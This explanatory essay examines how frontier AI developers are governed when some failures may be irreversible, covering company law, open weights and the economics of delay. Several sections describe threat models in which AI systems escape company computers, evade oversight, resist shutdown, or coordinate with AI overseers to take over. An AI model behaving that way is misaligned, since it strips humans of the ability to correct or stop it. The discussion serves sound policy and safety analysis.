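# Governing frontier AI developers when a single failure may be irreversible

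## Who governs the companies that build the most capable AI?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A model is a very large mathematical function fitted by computer to examples of text, pictures, sound and program code. People use it to answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks on a computer. Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train models at this level.

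Companies and governments mostly improve by trying a policy, observing its errors and changing it. This approach is harder to rely on with frontier AI because some failures may be irreversible, meaning that the people affected could no longer restore what they had lost or correct the cause. Preventing such a failure depends on who holds power over a developer and whether they can use it before the harm occurs.

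### The companies

Definitions of frontier AI vary. California's 2025 law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose yearly revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is classed as large and has heavier duties. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do, without setting a computing threshold.

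If a law covers developers based on how much computing they use to train a model, they can calculate that amount before training and know whether the law will apply. But this approach can miss a strong model trained with little computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one way to make such a model, called distillation. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a more powerful one, which gives it much of the stronger model's ability with far less computing. A law based on capability would cover the distilled model, but only after tests had shown what it could do.

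The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a reasonable working list of the companies that build the most capable AI. In July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded the safety practices of nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

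Some of these companies are linked by ownership or partnership. According to IBTimes' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*, Google's parent Alphabet owns about 13.7% of Anthropic while competing with it, and Amazon owns about 14.7%. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest partner and sells rival products to the same corporate customers. xAI merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2026. Anthropic and SpaceX are now publicly traded, while OpenAI remains private and is valued at about $1.25 trillion.

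### Where the decisions fall

A developer gathers data, trains a model on it, refines the model, builds it into a product, deploys the product and keeps updating it. Along the way, it decides whether to start a training run, whether to let its own staff use the result, whether to give the public access and whether to publish the model itself.

Pre-training, the first long phase of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computers process billions or trillions of examples and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. Because so much money is at stake, executives have to commit to a run well before anyone can test the resulting model, so they judge it from the behaviour of earlier and smaller ones. Once the run is under way, someone could steal the weights and run the model, even if the company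 never releases it.

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work. Companies often use their newest systems internally first, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this step deserves as much attention as a public launch. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The model may also be able to change the company's code or launch further training runs, which no public chatbot can do. The company knows its users and controls the setting, which is a reason to allow this, but outsiders see almost nothing. Internal use doesn't draw the complaints, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a public product does. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which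 submit trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing.

It can also be hard to say when internal deployment began, because staff can retrain an internal system and connect it to other systems week by week, with no launch date on which someone has to approve it.

When a developer releases a model to the public, customers usually reach it over the internet while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can then keep records, block some requests, change the model or switch it off. It can also choose who may use the model. OpenAI limits its security model GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

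When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further, which can include training away its safeguards. Baidu, the Chinese search company, published the weights of a recent low-cost model. Publication lets independent researchers study a model directly and frees users from depending on a few suppliers, but it also ends the developer's control over that model.

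### What company law says about the people in charge

Delaware law matters most for internal governance because OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in that US state. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do. Shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive and other senior executives. These executives run the business day to day.

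Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of someone who looks after other people's interests. It consists of a duty of loyalty, to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves, and a duty of care, to make informed decisions. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to its corporate law, judges will not second-guess a decision that disinterested directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Directors generally breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent, and even then a company may exempt them from paying damages.

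A board has little to fear from the courts whether it delays a profitable model for considered reasons or releases a risky one after a proper discussion. The guide does mention one firm limit, which is that directors may not have the company break the law to make money and must try in good faith to see that it complies. An optional safety practice therefore becomes part of the directors' duty once a legislature requires it.

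A controlling shareholder has enough votes to decide who sits on the board. Delaware's definition covers anyone who holds a majority of the votes, has the right to pick a majority of the directors, or holds at least a third of the votes plus managerial power that amounts to the same control. Delaware courts maintain that the board remains in charge even when a company has a controlling shareholder, but directors know that holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove them without giving a reason.

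Voting power need not be proportional to investment, however. A company can create a special class of shares whose holders alone elect certain directors, and only those holders can then remove those directors without cause. This allows a company to give a trust or foundation power over its board, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done in different ways.

Both companies are also public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require directors of these for-profit companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding document. Enforcement is weak. Directors owe no duty to the public that is meant to benefit, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed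 on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The second threshold can be far lower. At the valuation above, 2% of OpenAI is worth about $25 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,100 Anthropic shares at $83 each, the price at which it went public.

*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports the first Delaware ruling on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors, issued on 29 July 2026. A private company short of capital had accepted financing that would raise two investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value for shareholders. The court dismissed the claims, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation must instead weigh shareholders' financial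 interests, the interests of others materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. They satisfy the law if they are informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve the decision.

I would not read much more into one ruling about money, because nobody in the case accused the directors of neglecting the public benefit.

### Who can constrain a developer, and when

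| Who | What they can do | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Refuse a training run or a release; dismiss executives | Before, if it learns of the danger in time |
| Executives | Decide what to train, use and release | Before |
| Safety staff | Test models, object, warn the board or the authorities | Before; afterwards as witnesses |
| Trust or foundation above the board | Choose or remove directors | Before, but indirectly |
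| Auditors and outside testers | Check models and the company's claims | Before, if the company lets them in early enough |
| Regulators | Require plans, tests and reports; order changes; impose fines | Both |
| Courts | Award damages; order a company to stop | Mostly after |
| Insurers | Set conditions for cover; pay claims | Conditions before, payment after |
| Rivals | Agree on common limits, or press each other to go faster | Before |
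| Other states | Restrict a product in their own market; negotiate limits | Both |

Insiders have the advantage of timing, but their legal power to act early is useful only if they can make their decisions last. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe how OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back five days after his dismissal, with a largely new board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not keep the company running without him. Investors can also apply pressure more quietly, through the board seats that Fan and Nguyen say start-up funders commonly insist on.

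Outsiders face less of this pressure, but they also know less about what companies are building, and a regulator cannot halt an internal model it does not know exists. Many governments also lack the institutions and procedures to act early. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as controlling deployment and reporting incidents. Public ratings, such as the Future of Life Institute's, influence a company only if it cares about its reputation.

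Institutions that respond to harm can also help prevent it. A company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care, and investigating one accident can prevent the next. Both work only if, after the harm, the company can still pay and the public can still use what it has learned.

### An update and a file

Suppose a developer updates its public chatbot on Monday, and the new version starts giving some users dangerous medical advice. Complaints arrive that evening, and engineers find the fault and restore the old version on Tuesday. This doesn't help anyone who may already have been harmed, but it removes the cause, and the company can add a test so that the same fault does not reach users again. The total harm is roughly the harm done per day multiplied by the number of days the faulty version runs, and the company controls how long it runs.

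Now suppose that the developer publishes a model's weights on Monday, and on Tuesday a researcher shows that a little extra training makes the model a capable assistant for building a biological weapon. The developer deletes the file from its website, but thousands of people already have it. The developer has no list of them, cannot see what they do with the model, and cannot correct their copies. It can apply the lesson to its next model, but not to the one already in circulation. Here the developer no longer decides *d*, and *r* may rise as people find new uses for the file.

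Every body in the table could help with the chatbot, including those that act only after harm. Once the weights are published, a fine or court order may punish the developer or deter others, but it cannot bring back the copies. To stop publication, someone had to act by Monday, before Tuesday's evidence was available.

Publishing a model's weights may do little harm. The model may have no dangerous abilities, and if it does, others can sometimes adapt, for instance by repairing the software it attacks. Waiting to publish also means that some research is not done and some products are not made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may be useless or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The World Internet Conference proposes treating cases differently. Where damage may be widespread and hard to reverse, it wants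 tests and capability thresholds in place before deployment, and a way to roll back or shut down the system afterwards, which developers lose once they publish the weights.

### What the models can do in December 2026

The leading models now work as agents. Given a goal, they plan, use software tools and carry out many steps with little human intervention. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to rank first on the index of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. PYMNTS also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Models also increasingly help build their successors. Kwon and Casper note that by January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive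 was already estimating that AI had written about 90% of the company's internal code.

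## Which failures at an AI developer could not be undone?

An AI developer can repair most of what goes wrong. It can retrain a faulty model, compensate customers or rebuild its computers after an attack, and it can weigh the likely cost of such repairs against the benefit of taking the risk. A few failures could not be repaired, because nothing would be left to repair or nobody would be able to do it. A company or government has to decide in advance how much to give up to avoid these failures.

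### Costly repairs and impossible ones

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group would have the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. It uses this practical test because nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. One example is the invention of nuclear weapons, which altered how great powers weigh the risks of war.

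Rules for AI companies do not always distinguish damage that is difficult to reverse from damage that is impossible to reverse. According to *EU's general purpose AI code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers compiling their list of systemic risks must consider whether the damage would be "difficult or impossible to reverse". Combining the two does little harm in a list of risks to investigate, but it matters more when a company is deciding whether to wait, because the case for waiting is much stronger if the damage could never be repaired.

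The same kind of failure can fall on either side of the line.

| Failure | Costly to reverse | Impossible to reverse | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of model weights | Investigators recover the only stolen copy before anyone uses it | Copies reach many holders, or one holder beyond the reach of any police | Prepare defences; protect the next model |
| Seizure of power by a few people | The group rules for some years and then falls | The group can defeat every challenger indefinitely | Very little |
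| Loss of control to AI systems | Staff lose control of a system, then shut it down | The systems can defeat every attempt to stop or correct them | Very little |
| Extinction | A disaster kills many people, and the survivors rebuild | Everyone dies | Nothing |

Loss of the weights is the least severe of the four. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of published weights as a shared international problem because copies cross borders. It recommends that developers test how bad the worst misuse could be before they release a model, by retraining it to cause harm. It also calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation, because prevention alone will not be enough.

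The harm from leaked model weights depends on what people can do with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated in February that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. If that gap holds, a leak mostly gives the public an ability some months earlier than it would have had it anyway. Losing those months of preparation could matter a great deal if the model helps people build weapons, and very little if it writes better advertising. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far, but warns against taking this as evidence of safety. The record covers only earlier models, which were weaker than the ones now arriving.

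The most important question about a seizure of power is how long it would last. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classes an "ephemeral global tyranny" as a worldwide and crushing disaster, but not an existential one, since later generations would escape it. Tyrannies have so far ended partly because rulers need soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that did this work and obeyed one small group would remove that limit.

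Humans could lose control to AI systems only if those systems could evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Experts differ widely on how likely such a loss of control is.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for desirable development. One of his four classes is permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never reach something close to the highest possible level of technology. Cremer and Kemp, two researchers critical of this tradition, object that defining the risk by lost future value builds in one group's values, which most people do not share. The objection is weaker for the four failures in the table, because hardly anyone needs a theory of humanity's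 potential to want to avoid extinction or permanent subjection. It is stronger when somebody uses the theory to argue that delay is itself a catastrophe.

### How AI systems could come to be able to take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines loss of control more closely in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He starts from a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. Before AI systems have this advantage, any attempt would fail, but once they have it, people are safe only if the systems do not try. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AI systems could come to have this advantage.

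A single AI system might be able to take over without help from any other. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one system if, roughly, they share an origin and work towards the same outcome, so a million copies of one company's model could be a single system. He thinks people can avoid a situation where one system could take over, and should work to do so, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any one system. That becomes difficult if a system can copy or improve itself very quickly, or starts far ahead of everything else.

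Keeping one powerful AI system in check may require other powerful AI systems. Defending a network against a superhuman hacker may take a superhuman defender, and people may need an AI overseer for an AI assistant whose work they cannot follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that developers already automate major parts of their safety work and oversight in this way. The overseers and the systems they oversee might then be able to take over together. To prevent this, people could rely more on human work and on software that does not pursue goals, or deny the systems any private channel for coordinating. Carlsmith thinks cutting off private channels may work for systems only somewhat better than humans. But he expects that if development continues unabated, some set of AI systems will eventually be able to take over by coordinating.

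Cutting off communication between AI systems would not help if many of them sought power at about the same time for separate reasons. A war or natural disaster could make the attempt more promising for all of them at once. Seeing one system try could do the same, especially if the others expected its failure to bring tighter controls on them. Carlsmith considers this case even harder to avoid.

He is more hopeful about cases where uncoordinated attempts would have to build up over a long period. If a second system escapes from a company's computers six months after the first, people have had half a year to deal with the first escape, rather than the few days they would have if the two came close together.

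Carlsmith does not estimate how likely any system is to try. That depends on the system's motives, and on whether developers can learn enough about those motives when less is at stake. He also doubts that there will be one identifiable moment of danger, because each new system may have a somewhat better chance of succeeding than the last.

Before release, a company's testers usually examine one model at a time, which helps them judge whether that model could take over alone. His other three cases depend on what else is running, including other companies' models, so a board that asks only about its own product would miss them.

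### Collapse by small steps

One reader replied to Carlsmith that people could lose meaningful control without any AI system gaining a decisive advantage. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops a view of this kind. In this "accumulative" account, smaller harms from AI build up over a long time and weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing on the subject instead pictures a "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden large event caused by a very advanced system.

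The smaller harms are familiar, such as misinformation, loss of privacy, unfair automated decisions, malicious use and economic disruption. Kasirzadeh compares their accumulation to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible. Similarly, each addition to a nuclear arsenal slightly raises the danger of war.

If many reversible harms can add up to an irreversible one, there may be no single decision for a board to refuse, because each product could pass a sensible review. A regulator would need to measure the condition of society as well as the properties of models.

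But the account depends on damage building up faster than societies can repair it. Societies respond to misinformation and cyberattacks, and a slow process gives them time to do so. For this reason, Carlsmith finds gradual attempts to gain power easier to stop. Kasirzadeh's graph of rising severity is schematic and contains no measurements. The climate comparison works because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time. Some harms from AI, such as dependence on systems that nobody can do without, may last in a similar way, but others fade once somebody fixes the cause.

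### Are these failures too speculative to plan for?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support and unjustifiably precise numbers. One paper suggested that a particular kind of AI system could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%, while another argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which AI development depends. Bareis and colleagues also worry that imagined takeovers distract officials from the power of large technology companies and from harms to people now.

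They draw on the philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few authors in their sample to take physical limits seriously. Thorstad argued that runaway growth in machine intelligence would meet bottlenecks, because hardware was improving more slowly and each advance took more research effort than the last. The research bottleneck may be less severe now that AI does much of the developers' coding, but chips and electricity are still limits.

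The review is a fair criticism of the papers it covers, but it is weaker evidence about the risk itself, because a danger can be large even if people have argued for it badly. Bareis and colleagues searched databases in September 2024 and included only peer-reviewed work, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their sample did not include Carlsmith's essay, for instance.

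Bostrom makes the related point that when a risk estimate is reassuringly low, most of the risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1%. The possible mistake then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The argument does not justify high estimates, which can also contain mistakes.

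Even a low yearly risk becomes significant if people keep taking it. If the chance of an irreversible failure is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. At 0.1% a year, the 20-year risk is about 2%. Keeping it below 1% would require a yearly risk below about 0.05%.

This calculation assumes a known and constant risk. But people do not know whether the danger exists, and each safe year is some evidence that it does not. More capable models may also raise the risk over time. The 18% is therefore an illustration of how a persistent risk adds up, not a forecast.

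### What waiting is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) explains why it can be worth delaying an irreversible step even if one does not especially dislike risk. For example, a government that preserves a wild valley this year can still build on it next year, but it cannot get the valley back after building. If the government expects to learn more about the valley's value in the meantime, preserving it has an extra benefit that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict irreversible activities to some extent.

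The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, credits this idea to Arrow and Fisher and, independently, Claude Henry (1974). It defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and people have a chance to learn something by waiting.

Suppose a company can release a model now or test it for one period first. Release brings benefits of 10 a period for two periods. There is also a 10% chance that release, whenever it happens, causes an irreversible loss of 150. The test never rejects a safe model, and a benefit next period counts as much as one today.

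Releasing now is worth 5, which is 20 in benefits minus an expected loss of 15. If the company waits for a perfect test, it gives up the first period's benefit. It then has a 90% chance of finding that the model is safe and gaining 10 by releasing it, so waiting is worth 9.

All of that 9 comes from the information. If a company waited and learned nothing, releasing the model would be worth 10 minus 15, or −5, and the company would do better never to release it.

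If the test catches only half the bad cases, the company still gains 9 from the safe ones. But in 5% of all cases it releases a dangerous model that has passed the test, for a result of 10 minus 150. These cases lower the expected value by 7, so waiting is worth only 2, and releasing now is better. Waiting always gives up the first period's benefit of 10. A perfect test recovers 14, because it avoids an expected loss of 15 but gives up 1 in benefits from the models it rejects. A test therefore has to catch more than 10/14 of the bad cases, about 71%, for waiting to be better than releasing now.

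| Irreversible loss | Share of bad cases the test catches | Release now | Wait, then release if the model passes | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | All | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 150 | Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 300 | All | −10 | 9 | 0 |
| 300 | Half | −10 | −5.5 | 0 |

With a loss of 300 and the half-good test, the best choice is never to release. Waiting for the test is better than releasing now, but passing such a weak test wouldn't justify a release. The test would have to catch about 69% of bad cases before waiting was better than never releasing.

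A larger possible loss may strengthen the case for a permanent refusal rather than a short delay, unless somebody can improve the test. A company that announces a pause for safety testing should be able to estimate how many dangerous models its tests would catch.

The 10% is the hardest part of the example to defend. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) proposes a method for cases in which nobody can give a credible probability. Decision-makers choose the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then decide how much weight to put on the worst. Here, releasing now gives 20 at best and −130 at worst, while waiting for a perfect test gives 10 at best and 0 at worst. Waiting is the better choice if the worst case gets a weight above one-fourteenth, or about 7%.

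With only two possible outcomes, that weight works exactly like a probability, so the method still requires a difficult judgment. However, it leaves that judgment to accountable officials instead of hiding it in a technical estimate. The method also counts the best case, so it doesn't automatically favour caution.

A company can also release a model to some users first. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that some standard conclusions need changing when a developer can choose any amount of development, instead of all or nothing. A limited release is a middle course if the company can still withdraw the model. Giving the weights to a small group is a poor substitute, because any member can pass them to everyone else.

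### Spreading a risky technology through an economy

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage they cause grows with the technology's capability.

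Their rule for when a sector should switch looks like this, if the sector is equally suited to both technologies:

N − O > μλη × [ O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ) ]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the extra output from switching today. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is how fast it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. Their product is the current rate at which the sector risks getting stuck. The brackets contain the lifetime loss from being stuck, which is the old output the sector gives up plus the damage net of the new output. δ is the damage as a multiple of that new output. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the growth rate, converts a growing yearly amount into a single value today.

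As years pass without a disaster, one seems less likely, and more sectors should adopt the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. The estimated chance of disaster then falls to about 8% after 20 years without one. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

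There are two reasons for a better technology to spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Rapid growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters relatively little while permanent damage matters a great deal. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, however, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

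The 60-year figure is rough, because much of the extra delay comes from choosing a growth rate very close to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent yearly loss is worth about 71 times its first-year amount if growth is 2.6%, and 500 times if growth is 3.8%. Acemoglu and Lensman present their figures as a simple example and call for better estimates.

The finding about private companies depends less on the numbers. A firm that would bear only part of the damage switches to the technology too early. Separate taxes for each sector could correct this, but setting them requires detailed knowledge of the harms. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people are more confident that it is safe.

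Acemoglu and Lensman's model covers damage that an economy survives, such as disinformation, unemployment or repeated cyberattacks. Extinction would need a different treatment because the result would depend heavily on how much people dislike risk, and Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people are indifferent to risk.

### When waiting teaches nothing

All of this assumes that people learn about the danger while they wait. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they learn about it over time, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people can learn about harms only by using the technology.

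Suppose a technology produces benefits worth 10 per period for two periods, with a 20% chance that it also does harm of 40 per period. Wider use makes people more likely to discover any harm, and full use is certain to reveal it. If they can then withdraw the technology, full use from the start has an expected value of 10: 2 in the first period and 8 in the second. If they wait a period, they learn nothing about the harm, and full use in the second period has an expected value of only 2, so delay is a mistake even though the technology may be harmful.

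If they cannot withdraw it, releasing it to everyone at once is worth only 4. Releasing it to two-thirds of users first is worth about 4.7, because this gives a good chance of finding the harm while limiting how much of it becomes permanent. Gans's general result for irreversible adoption is that starting with partial use is best over a middle range of beliefs about the danger.

A developer can detect some dangers in its own laboratory, such as whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen. It may learn about others only from use, such as how millions of people come to depend on a chatbot or how AI systems from many companies behave together. Gans's argument for early use is strong where those harms are limited and the developer can still switch the model off. It does not support using a model to find out whether it could cause extinction, because the evidence would come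 too late to act on.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning that comes from both use and the passage of time. For example, some side effects appear only after many people have used a technology for years. They propose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. They prove that in their model this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company has privately learned or how much it stands to gain. If the company scales up more slowly than the limit allows because it has seen something worrying, society does no worse. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later. But the proof assumes a single company that cannot exceed the cap.

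Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that waiting can also give researchers and governments time to make the technology safer, for instance by developing vaccines or writing laws. In the example of the company testing its model, this would mean lowering the 10% as well as finding out which models belong to it.

Delay may also do lasting harm. The company in that example lost one period's benefit by waiting and could collect the next one in full. But if delaying AI also delays a medicine, the people who die before it arrives are an irreversible loss. Caution can also discourage work that nobody has banned. Gans cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. And while one company waits, a less careful rival may take the risk anyway.

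Waiting for the perfect test was worth 9 and releasing now was worth 5, so releasing now would be the better choice if delay caused a lasting loss greater than 4.

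## Can rules improve by trial and error when one error may be final?

Karl Popper, Charles Lindblom, David Collingridge and Aaron Wildavsky explained why trying a policy and correcting its errors usually works better than planning everything beforehand. Their arguments depend on conditions that some decisions about frontier AI do not meet.

### The case for small steps

Popper, a philosopher of science, called his approach "piecemeal social engineering". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, watch the effects and adjust. If a government rebuilds many institutions at once and things get worse, nobody can tell which change caused the problem. Popper also warned that planners who silence their critics lose the information they need to notice mistakes.

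Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, quotes Popper's call for "blueprints for single institutions", such as unemployment insurance or arbitration courts. A badly designed insurance scheme hurts people, but a parliament can amend it. Popper relied on this, writing that if such plans go wrong, "the damage is not very great" (quoted on the website *popper reality*). Alexander objects that some problems are so closely linked that solving one makes another worse, so reformers have to consider them all together. That is a fair limit on the method, but it doesn't make large irreversible experiments any safer.

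In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, the political scientist Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator in charge of inflation policy to show what officials do in practice. In theory, the administrator could rank every relevant value and compare every possible policy. A more practical administrator picks a simple goal such as stable prices, compares a few familiar policies, and uses past experience with small steps to predict what similar steps will do. He expects only partial success and repeats the process indefinitely. He can do this without a complete theory of the economy, as long as the next step is similar to earlier ones.

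Collingridge applied the same thinking to technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1908, for example, it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

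Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve this problem. He advised people to choose options whose mistakes they could find and correct quickly and cheaply. An AI developer following this advice would offer a model over the internet, where the developer can withdraw it, before considering publishing the weights.

Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. He concludes that some prediction is unavoidable, and that developers should pursue at least some correctable options. His objection is weaker when a plausible mistake would be catastrophic, because even a rough estimate can then justify a large expense.

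### The cost of forbidding mistakes

Wildavsky (1979), another political scientist, defended trial and error just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, he attacked the principle that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against error. The steam engine, he wrote, would never have passed such a test. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and engineers make later ones safer by finding the faults in earlier ones. With fewer trials, they correct fewer faults.

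Guaranteeing safety is also extremely expensive, because it means ruling out one imagined accident after another. Small organisations cannot afford this, so the activity moves to a few large ones. Wildavsky expected large organisations to respond to surprises slowly and all in the same way, which would make an unexpected failure more damaging. He preferred many independent attempts. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous* describes Wildavsky's view that large numbers of people making "small forays" build up a society's knowledge of hazards, although some of them come to harm.

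Forbidding something new can also leave an existing danger in place. If a government banned AI systems that search software for flaws, attackers could still exploit flaws that defenders could have used those systems to find and repair. A ban may even increase the danger. Contemporary Thinkers summarises Wildavsky's example of a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If regulators ban it, manufacturers may replace it with one that people know much less about.

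Wildavsky did not want to leave everything to trial and error. He thought a society needs both anticipation, which means preventing harm beforehand, and resilience, which means recovering from harm that nobody expected. But he wanted society to guard in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous harms. He would even have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he again accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that learning from error is usually the better strategy.

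In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) write that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people could not rely on trial and error and would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. But people can imagine a potentially limitless number of disasters, and a society could use up its resources preparing for ones that never happen. Anyone who wants to suspend trial and error for AI should therefore name a few failures and explain how they could come about, because a vague fear that something terrible might happen would justify forbidding almost anything.

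### A failure nobody can learn from

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks. People learned to manage risk through car accidents, epidemics and wars, which left survivors who could do better next time. For existential risks, they would need the foresight to identify new threats and the willingness to pay for prevention before anything had gone wrong.

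One of his examples is the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Scientists now know this was physically impossible, but those in charge had to decide with the knowledge they had. They could not settle the question by trial and error, because a bad result would have killed everyone who might have learned from it.

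Bostrom mentions an exception in a footnote. Small meteors hit the Earth fairly often, and the record of these impacts helps scientists estimate the chance of a very large one. He thought most serious existential risks had no such milder version. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns whether weaker AI systems can provide similar evidence about the risks of more powerful ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned for two decades that AI could cause human extinction, thinks rules mostly cannot improve this way. He argues that developers must solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, well enough before they first run a system capable of killing everyone, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. He calls that first run the "first critical try". Developers will have practised only on systems too weak to kill everyone,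 and he expects many of the methods that worked on those systems to fail on a much more capable one.

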